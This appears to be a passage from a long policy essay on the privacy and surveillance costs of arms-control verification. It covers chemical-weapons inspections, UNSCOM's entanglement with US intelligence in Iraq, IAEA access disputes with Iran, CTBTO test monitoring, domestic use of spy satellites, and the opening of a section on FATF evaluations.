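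Congress set out the detailed procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant. It must show the judge that the site falls under the treaty and that the inspection follows the treaty's rules, but it does not need evidence of wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime.

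The Act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining. This stops those regulators from using a treaty visit to look for pollution or unsafe machinery. Other countries also send an official. In India, an enforcement officer must observe everything the inspectors do, according to NACWC, the national authority for the treaty.

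Two further provisions, which have little to do with privacy, forbid sending inspectors' samples from the United States to a laboratory abroad and let the president refuse any inspection he judges a threat to national security.

Critics in the arms control field argue that these conditions weaken verification. A challenge inspection tests a suspicion, which may fall short of probable cause. The American government would also have to go to court on behalf of the state accusing it, perhaps with intelligence that the accuser did not want to disclose. The presidential veto conflicts with the treaty, which gives the host no right of refusal. Keeping samples in the United States removes a useful safeguard. When Ukraine supplied samples from the front line, the OPCW sent them to two laboratories, which separately confirmed the presence of the tear gas CS. An approved laboratory in the United States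 could still test an American sample, but a rival government might not trust the result. Any other member could claim the same exemptions.

Defenders reply that without such conditions the United States would not have joined. Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, which approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The senators attached 28 conditions, including the warrant rules and the ban on sending samples abroad. The United States later destroyed its entire declared stockpile, as the OPCW confirmed in July 2023.

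The reply is more convincing for the warrants than for the veto or the ban on exporting samples. The Constitution probably required some judicial check, and the treaty allowed for one. The Constitution did not require the veto or the export ban, which won votes by limiting the inspectors. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so how much the stricter warrant would hamper one is unknown.

### *Bond v. United States*

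The same Act made it a federal crime for anyone to use a chemical weapon. It defined a toxic chemical as any that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and exempted peaceful uses. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. Over several months she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Postal inspectors filmed Bond with hidden cameras, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon.

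In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Carol Anne Bond's conviction under the law implementing the convention could not stand. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. The other three thought the law did cover her conduct, but that Congress had no power to extend it that far.

No treaty inspector was involved in *Bond*. The treaty reached a private quarrel through the criminal law that implements it, which defines chemical weapons broadly, while inspections work from lists of chemicals. The definition is broad because a poisoner could otherwise choose an unlisted substance. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is on none of the treaty's schedules. The OPCW's Director-General replied that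 any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon. A treaty may need both a broad ban and narrow inspections, and *Bond* shows why domestic courts have to limit how the ban is applied.

### What protects the people nearby

In routine inspections, the OPCW checks a factory's chemicals, equipment and production records. It keeps the inspection reports, and the national authority keeps the declarations they are based on. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 exempts companies' confidential data from freedom-of-information requests but lets other federal agencies use it to enforce any law. Data held by the national government is therefore easier to reuse for other purposes than data held by the OPCW.

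Changing what inspectors look for takes a public decision by the member states. They first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, after an attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Governments also receive the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors and accept each one in writing, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. A company knows the purpose of the visit and its staff are present, so it would probably notice if inspectors strayed from that purpose. People who live nearby have no similar role in checking on inspectors, even though inspectors on a challenge inspection could film vehicles at the gate and take air or soil samples just outside the fence.

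Law, notice and a short list of chemicals, rather than cryptography, protect against domestic surveillance in these inspections. The list provides much of that protection, because a test for sarin reveals nothing about a worker's opinions, whereas a check on a data centre's computations might. The law varies by country. By November 2025, 131 members had passed comprehensive legislation to carry out the treaty, and 62 had passed only part of it or none.

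Investigations of suspected weapons programmes collect far more information than routine visits do. In January 2026 Syria handed the OPCW 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, which OPCW staff scanned for analysis. They have also interviewed scientists from Syria's old weapons programme. Records like these are likely to identify individuals, and some could help convict people of serious crimes or expose them to revenge.

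The inspections also leave out the chemicals that a government is most likely to use on its own citizens. The treaty allows police to use tear gas. Members must declare their stocks but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so inspectors do not routinely check what police forces keep in their stores. Stricker reports allegations that Iran may have used poisonous chemicals against protesters in January 2026.

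## Weapons inspections and spying in Iraq and Iran

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiated in advance how far inspectors could go, but Iraq had little say over its inspections. After an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq complied. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the country's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA took on the nuclear programme.

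### Why UNSCOM turned to intelligence agencies

UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, question officials, examine records, take samples abroad and fly over the country. Iraq had no general right to the managed access that chemical plants have. An earlier failure helps to explain these wide powers. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, recalls in an interview with the American television documentary series FRONTLINE (*David Kay*) that the IAEA had inspected three Iraqi sites twice a year for a decade. The sites were 300 yards apart among more than 200 other buildings, which the agency had not asked to see.

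Even with wide access, the inspectors needed help finding evidence, because Iraqi officials kept moving it. In FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), Kay doubts that he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other tips. The UN employed nobody trained to read such photographs, so UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments, which kept paying them. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane. TIME reported in January 1999 that 40 or more other countries had contributed, and that Russia had sent a senior KGB officer.

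Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in 1991, found the American analysis inadequate. He took the U-2 photographs to Israel with permission from UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and from Washington. Israeli analysts added what they knew about each building, and Israel saw American pictures of an enemy's territory. In FRONTLINE's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter says that without Israeli help the inspectors would have run out of leads by the end of 1995.

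In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam, also hid the weapons, so UNSCOM could not track them without also tracking his bodyguards, at a time when the United States wanted him out of power.

### The scanners

Ritter proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners and recorders supplied by Israel, and Ekeus approved the first missions in 1996. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described the operation in the Washington Post on 8 January 1999. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduced their article for a campaign group's mailing list.

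The inspectors recorded the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security forces, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the tapes. In some messages, the security forces warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming and told staff to hide things. Analysts always decoded the warnings too late for inspectors to act on them, but the messages showed how Iraq concealed its material. Early in 1997 Ekeus told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

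In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. American officials said the inspectors would be in danger if the Iraqis caught them with scanners, while Ritter says Washington wanted sole control of the intelligence. According to TIME, agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as members of UNSCOM and hid automatic receivers in ordinary-looking objects. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping service, chose which frequencies the receivers followed. The recordings went by satellite to NSA headquarters in Maryland. Only Ekeus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. The NSA returned only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had returned complete ones.

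American officials conceded most of this in January 1999. They confirmed that Washington had kept material that did not concern weapons, including some that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government, though they said it had proved of little use. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports their defence that UN resolutions called for such help and that Iraq had chosen to have the same units guard its weapons and its ruler. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's reply: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!"

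The officials also insisted that UNSCOM had received everything relevant to its work, but UNSCOM had no way to check this. At one point its staff grew so suspicious that the Americans invited them to Maryland to look at the raw material.

### The camera relays

On 2 March 1999 the Post reported an operation that is harder to defend. UNSCOM staff had to drive out regularly to change the tapes and batteries in their cameras at Iraqi weapons facilities. The United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures live to Baghdad. According to the Post, the technicians who installed the relays in 1996 were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation differed from the scanners in that UNSCOM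 did not know about the antennas and the messages they were meant to intercept had nothing to do with banned weapons.

The Post relied on documents and unnamed American officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States had done was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied knowing. Ekeus told FRONTLINE that the operation was wrong and showed a "fatal lack of judgment" by those who ordered it. Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

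Ritter would not confirm the story, but he says he once came across activity in Iraq that looked to him like American spying under UNSCOM's name. He says he took his concerns to Duelfer, who advised him to "stop digging" or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter put his concerns in a memorandum to Duelfer but did not tell Ekeus, because, he says, he was an American above all else.

Ritter has less evidence for his other accusations. In June 1996, nine CIA covert operatives served on an inspection team that was trying to enter sites of the Special Republican Guard, while the CIA was backing a coup by officers of the same force. Ritter says that the nine did UNSCOM's work and that he has "no direct evidence" that they did anything else. He also believes that the United States used his team's findings to pick targets when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, because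 bombs hit the sleeping quarters of a barracks that, he says, only his inspectors had seen. Butler strongly doubted this, since the Pentagon had so many other sources. Officials told TIME that the receivers had picked up details of possible targets but had helped "only moderately".

Ritter was not a neutral witness, since he had resigned in August 1998 to protest US policy and the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel. But officials confirmed his main complaint, that UNSCOM lost control of what the receivers collected.

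### Who chose what to collect

Ritter argued that the scanners were an inspection tool as long as Ekeus controlled them, even if spies used the same methods. During that time, UNSCOM decided what to record and saw full transcripts. Once the NSA ran the receivers, UNSCOM had to accept whatever selection it was given. If the Post was right about the relays, UNSCOM was also maintaining an American listening network without knowing it. Iraq could not examine any of this equipment.

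In the year the relays were installed, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began designing a warhead detector that the inspected country would build and certify. Iraq could not have built or certified the scanners, because they worked only while it did not know about them. But it knew about the cameras, and its engineers could have opened the relays' transmitters alongside UNSCOM's without learning much that would help them cheat. Covert collection and open monitoring need different safeguards, and in Iraq the same foreign government supplied both.

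### What UNMOVIC changed

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October. UN staff left just before the December bombing, and UNSCOM never went back. In March 1999 a UN review panel recommended monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive, but carried out by UN employees wherever possible. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a Swede who had headed the IAEA.

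UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most of its staff UN employees on UN pay, and the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. Outside specialists would train with UNMOVIC and work under UN contracts. UNMOVIC could use experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNSCOM's inspectors had also been told to take no outside instructions, so the larger change was in who employed the inspectors.

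UNMOVIC could receive intelligence from governments but not supply it. Its staff could ask questions to clarify a tip, but "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only" (quoted in Rice, 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*). This rule prevented exchanges like the one with Israel, which benefited both sides, and left UNMOVIC with nothing to trade for information.

These reforms dealt with people and paperwork. They would have made the NSA's arrangement with UNSCOM very hard to repeat, but they would not by themselves have exposed an antenna inside a donated relay, because UNSCOM had never knowingly passed on what such an antenna collected. UNMOVIC kept all of UNSCOM's rights of access, so an infiltrator could still have seen a great deal.

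Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until November 2002. UNMOVIC's inspectors had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological agents when they left in March 2003, days before the United States invaded. The search after the invasion found none either.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol

Iran chose to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from a permanent agency, the IAEA. Safeguards are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to show that nothing has moved between visits. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

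The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% is 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

Because these agreements concentrate on declared material, Iraq could hide a weapons programme next to inspected buildings. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement. A state that adopts it also declares uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for other buildings at a site they are already inspecting, and they can wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium.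 The host may ask for managed access. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 under a deal that limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States left the deal.

Iran has more control over inspections than Iraq ever had. It can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 it barred several of the most experienced. The International Atomic Energy Agency must also protect confidential information. From February 2021 Iran kept the recordings from some of the agency's cameras and said it would hand them over only if sanctions ended. Letting the host keep recordings can prevent leaks, but it can also prevent verification, and in this case the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

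### Iran's charge against the agency

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Shortly before the attack, Iranian media claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. They cited documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel, but outsiders have not confirmed the claim. Iranian officials also said that a critical IAEA report and a vote of the agency's board the day before the attack had prepared the ground for it. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war, and that its contents were not new.

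The strikes are weak evidence of a leak from the IAEA. The plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for more than 15 years, and the United States, Britain and France had revealed Fordow from their own intelligence. The agency also could not have leaked the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about that plant in June 2025, and the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

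Some inspection findings reach Iran's enemies without any spying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends confidential quarterly reports to its member states, which include the United States and Israel. On 13 November 2026, an Associated Press article and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the latest report on the day the agency sent it. Iran has also protested to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurance that nobody would disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. The agency can discipline its employees, but it cannot stop a government from trying to buy information from them.

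Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA within days of the ceasefire in June 2025, and inspectors left the country in early July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. The agency's board then passed a resolution on Iran, and the Iranian foreign minister declared the Cairo agreement terminated (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

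The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear facilities during the war that followed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported from the IAEA's November board meeting that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, in the previous quarter. Nobody outside Iran can account for the highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

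Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran says that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, but that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Both points can be true, because the treaty contains no exemption for a state under threat, but an accurate, up-to-date inventory of the uranium's locations would help anyone planning the next strike, even if every inspector were honest.

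### The cost to later agreements

Annan, Butler and Ekeus all feared in 1999 that the spying charges would make future arms agreements harder to verify. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, long before anyone installed hidden antennas. Kay maintained that Iraq, not the CIA, had undermined UNSCOM. He also called the reliance on intelligence services "a bargain with the devil", because spies would eventually use the access for their own purposes.

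The clearest harm was that for almost four years after December 1998, no UN weapons inspectors worked on Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and governments relied on guesses that turned out to be wrong. The spying was only partly responsible for this gap, but it helped to discredit the one body that might have closed it. It also gave every later host of inspectors a documented precedent to cite. Iran can argue that inspection access can serve a hostile government without proving that the IAEA leaks, and Chinese officials have voiced a similar suspicion about monitoring features in American AI chips. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such cases raise the security cost of transparency, so a state may refuse a check that it would otherwise have accepted.

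### Foreign spying and domestic surveillance

All the spying that officials conceded in 1999 was foreign espionage, in which the United States targeted the Iraqi government by listening to its security forces. TIME reported that British analysts went through thousands of hours of recordings and found 99% of them useless, so the scanners may well have picked up people of no interest to anyone. But the recordings went to London, Tel Aviv and Maryland, not to the Iraqi police.

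There is no good public evidence that either Iraq or Iran used inspectors' data to watch its own population. Neither had much reason to, because the inspections produced photographs of factories and measurements of uranium, and both governments already had large security services with better ways of finding dissidents.

The more likely harm is to the people who meet the inspectors. Iraqi minders escorted UNSCOM's teams, so a factory worker who answered a question had to assume his own government was listening. In Iran, the $20 million reward gives the security services a new reason to watch scientists and plant staff, even those who have never spoken to a foreigner.

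## Nuclear-test sensors and spy satellites

States can check some agreements without sending inspectors, by detecting nuclear tests from another continent or photographing missile fields from orbit. The United States built reconnaissance satellites to observe the Soviet Union, but soon used them to photograph its own cities too. Scientists have also found civilian uses for the sensors that detect nuclear tests, but those uses pose little threat to privacy.

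### Four kinds of station

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It will take effect only when 44 listed states with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and nine have not. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, runs the treaty's International Monitoring System. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories.

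| Type of station | What it records | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in rock, sent continuously | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, sent on request | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Pressure waves in the air, too low to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 73 | 80 |

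Sound travels so far in seawater that 11 hydroacoustic stations can cover the oceans. They first did so in 2026, after engineers repaired one off Diego Garcia (CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*). Half of the planned radionuclide stations will also collect xenon. This gas hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out of the ground after an underground test even when the other debris stays sealed in the rock.

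The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, mostly within moments. The centre distributes about 14 terabytes of raw data and analysis a year to the 187 states that have signed the treaty, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The centre locates and measures events, but the member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Some lack the equipment or staff to use the data, and 17 have set up or revived national data centres since 2022, when the commission began a programme to help them.

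### How analysts recognised North Korea's tests

North Korea has not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and hosts no monitoring stations, so other countries had to detect its six tests from outside. On 3 September 2017, 36 seismic stations picked up a disturbance at 03:30 Universal Time. Member states received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) describes how analysts then expanded the data to 131 seismic stations, raised the magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 6.1 and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres around the known test site.

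An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and mostly produces compression waves, or P waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger sideways shear waves, or S waves. Analysts therefore calculate one magnitude from the P waves and another from waves along the earth's surface, which are related to the S waves. If the surface-wave magnitude is low relative to the P-wave magnitude, the event was probably an explosion. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) lists the data centre's figures for the six tests. The table also includes what the stations found in the air.

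| Test | P-wave magnitude | Surface-wave magnitude | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | no figure | detected in Canada |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | none |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | detected in Japan and Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.82 | 3.92 | none |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | none |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | inconclusive |

The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the ground motion.

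This comparison works for large events that distant stations can measure. For smaller ones, analysts use nearby stations to compare the strength of P and S waves at particular frequencies. Kitov and Rozhkov tried this on six weak events that followed the last two North Korean tests. At one station in South Korea, the chance that any of the six belonged with the explosions was less than 0.004%. They caution that the result may not apply to natural earthquakes in the area. One of the six came eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, and the CTBTO later concluded that it was consistent with the collapse of the underground cavity.

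Seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, but radioactive xenon can. Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station 7,500 kilometres away in Yellowknife, Canada, detected the gas (CTBTO, *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*). After the 2013 test, detection took about 55 days. After the 2017 test, South Korea reported xenon in its own samples, but the CTBTO could not tie the raised levels at its stations to the test (Fedchenko, *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*).

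Governments did not have to rely on Vienna. Fedchenko collects separate measurements of the 2017 test by institutes in Russia, China, the United States, South Korea and Sweden, which put the magnitude between 5.7 and 6.3. Norway's seismological institute measured 6.1 from 7,360 kilometres away. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* gives the formula it used to estimate the explosive yield in kilotons of TNT:

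magnitude = 0.75 × log₁₀(yield) + 4.3

The formula converts a magnitude of 6.1 to a yield of about 250 kilotons. Its constant, 4.3, comes from a Russian test site in the Arctic, because nobody outside North Korea has reliable yields for the Korean site. A magnitude of 5.7 gives about 75 kilotons, and 6.3 gives about 460. The institutes therefore agreed that a large explosion had occurred at that place and time, but not on its size.

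Small tests are harder to identify. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. They said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, and that China had muffled the explosion, a technique called decoupling. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two tiny events 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify nuclear tests only above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause from the data. They were also more than 100 kilometres from China's old test site, according to the arms control project Deep Cuts. China denied the charge. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections in such disputes, but only once it is in force. In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve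 its ability to detect small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

Even without a verdict, the shared network limited what an accuser could claim, since every signatory could examine the same two signals. But the network depends on the countries that host its stations. In 2020, the US State Department reported that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM.

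### Tsunamis, fallout and whales

The treaty provides the data to states for verification, so civilian use needed separate permission. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the member states agreed to let the commission send data directly to tsunami warning centres. Each country signs its own agreement, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd to do so. Researchers sign contracts for free access to particular data. At the end of 2025, 28 contracts were active, with 60 users in 13 countries. Scientists have used the data to study whale migration, climate change and monsoon rains. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the radionuclide stations tracked fallout across the northern hemisphere.

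These uses count as function creep, because governments built the network to detect nuclear explosions. But the members approved them, the agreements limit who receives which data, and using the data to study whales harms no one.

### The promise not to interfere with satellites

The stations serve all the signatories, but each state controls its own reconnaissance satellites. Arms control treaties call these satellites, together with a state's other remote sensors, "national technical means" of verification. The term entered treaties in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and long-range missiles in an Interim Agreement. In both, each side agreed to use its own technical means to check compliance, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to defeat them through deliberate concealment. The term let the two governments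 refer to spy satellites without naming them, which suited the US government because it did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

Later treaties, including New START, repeated the promise. It protected the satellites from interference by the other superpower, but it did not limit where a government could point them at home. Researchers now suggest using satellites to find undeclared AI data centres.

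### American satellites over American cities

Satellites also pass over their owners' territory. In the 1960s American operators photographed domestic sites just after launch to judge a camera's sharpness from objects of known size. Analysts also learned to recognise Soviet factories by studying pictures of American ones. *U.S. Reconnaissance Satellites* (Richelson, 2007) collects declassified documents showing that other uses soon followed. By 1968 one government office wanted advance pictures of 115 metropolitan areas for emergencies and already had pictures of 70. Analysts examined pictures of civil disturbances in Detroit. In 1973, when the CIA's director asked for a list of activities that might have exceeded the agency's legal powers, the photo analysts included their work on a civil disturbance. The same year, officials questioned whether the CIA should be helping the Environmental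 Protection Agency find investigative leads.

In 1975 a commission led by Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller investigated the CIA's activities inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance* summarises the commission's findings on photography. Most of the domestic pictures were used for purposes such as mapping, disaster relief, forest inventories and finding crop blight. A small share might have been used for law enforcement, which the commission considered outside the CIA's proper role. But it thought the legislators who barred the agency from police work in 1947 could not have foreseen satellites, and it saw nothing improper in continued civilian use.

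The government responded by creating the Civil Applications Committee. In *Establishment of the Committee for Civil Applications of Classified Overhead Photography*, Kissinger, Colby and Lynn made the Interior Department its chair and told the committee to vet civilian agencies' requests for the photography. Any domestic photography was to remain incidental to foreign intelligence. The committee was also supposed to prevent concern about improper use, but it could do little to reassure the public because its founding memorandum was classified "Secret".

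The committee continued after the Cold War. Intelligence agencies reportedly supplied pictures of the cabin of the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs, and provided imagery for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City.

### The National Applications Office

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some officials thought the government was making too little use of its satellites at home. In 2005 a study group led by Keith Hall, a former head of the agency that operates them, complained that worries about secrecy and civil liberties were "unreasonably operating to limit appropriate support" for defending the country. It proposed that the Department of Homeland Security handle requests from police as well as civilian agencies. The director of national intelligence gave the department this job in May 2007, through what became the National Applications Office.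 The public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal in August, and apparently so did Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the department. "There was no briefing, no hearing, no phone calls," he said at a hearing in September.

Supporters pointed out that the government had already paid for the satellites, which took sharper pictures than commercial ones and could be redirected in an emergency. Charles Allen, the department's intelligence chief, told the committee that federal agencies had lawfully used "National Technical Means" at home for decades, and that a dedicated office would replace improvised requests with an orderly process and legal reviews. The office's charter later ruled out intercepting communications.

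Opponents accepted the use of satellites for mapping and disaster relief but objected to giving police access to military systems whose abilities were secret. Lisa Graves of the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group, argued that this would fundamentally change the relationship between the government and the governed. Others noted that the Defense Department operates the satellites and that the law restricts the use of the military in policing. The benefit was also uncertain, because agencies might protect their sources by refusing to let police use the pictures in court.

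The constitutional position was unsettled. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to look into a fenced garden from an aircraft at 1,000 feet, but suggested in another case that satellite surveillance might require one. In 2001 it ruled that police need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera, because the device was not in general public use. That test protects people less as technology spreads, and good satellite pictures are now much easier to buy than in 2001.

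In December 2007 Congress barred the office from starting work until the department certified that the office complied with privacy law and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the certification. In November 2008 the auditor found that the department had not fully justified its certification. In June 2009 the new Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, cancelled the office, saying that other programmes served police better. The government did not publish the arrangements that remained.

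Since then, ordinary aerial photographs have also caused controversy. In 2022 the French tax authority reported that software had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial images. For six months in 2020 a company working for the Baltimore police photographed most of the city from aircraft for hours at a time. A federal appeals court ruled against the programme in 2021, after the flights had ended.

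### What the sensors could see and who controlled them

The seismic stations that Kitov and Rozhkov studied take 20 or 40 readings a second. Even the faster rate can only capture vibrations of up to 20 cycles a second, while a deep human voice starts at around 80. A government that put such a sensor under a dissident's house would be unable to hear what was said there, but satellites can photograph the house.

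Low resolution does not always protect privacy. Each person in the Baltimore pictures appeared as only about one pixel, but the police could follow a pixel from a crime scene and use cameras on the ground to identify the person. A seismic record is harder to use for surveillance because it does not show individual people.

Sharing data among many states makes it hard for one government to falsify the evidence or quietly change what the system looks for. It doesn't protect privacy, and people would be worse off if 187 governments held detailed photographs of their homes. In 2025 a working group of the member states approved new machine-learning software for detecting events, after experts had reviewed it. The United States also donated software for analysing seismic data, and specialists from 25 national data centres tested it. Nobody at UNSCOM seems to have checked the American radio relays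 in Iraq as thoroughly.

The stations are also fixed in places that the treaty lists, whereas a satellite's operator can choose a new target without anyone on the ground noticing. The American government chose its satellites' targets, held the pictures and decided who else could see them. During the war in Afghanistan, the government also bought exclusive rights to a private company's images of the area, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002). This avoided a likely court challenge to its power to make companies stop taking such images. No arms control treaty gave another state reason to object to domestic photography. The effective objections came from Congress, which could withhold the money, but only after a newspaper had revealed the plan.

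## International rules on money laundering and terrorist finance

Unlike arms treaties, none of which required the United States to photograph its own cities, international rules on money laundering require governments to have information collected about people in their own countries. Other governments grade them on how well they do this.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules on money laundering and terrorist finance. The G7 group of rich democracies set it up in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has about 40 members and a small secretariat in Paris, and it was not created by a treaty. Its 40 rules are officially "recommendations", but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, largely because refusing is expensive.

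### Grades and lists

Members check each other through "mutual evaluations". Officials from several other governments read a country's laws, spend two or three weeks there questioning ministries, police and banks, and draft a report for all the members to approve. The country receives 40 grades for its laws, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and 11 for results, from "high" to "low". For example, FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) gave Turkey the lowest grade for keeping money from terrorists and for keeping it from people who spread weapons of mass destruction.

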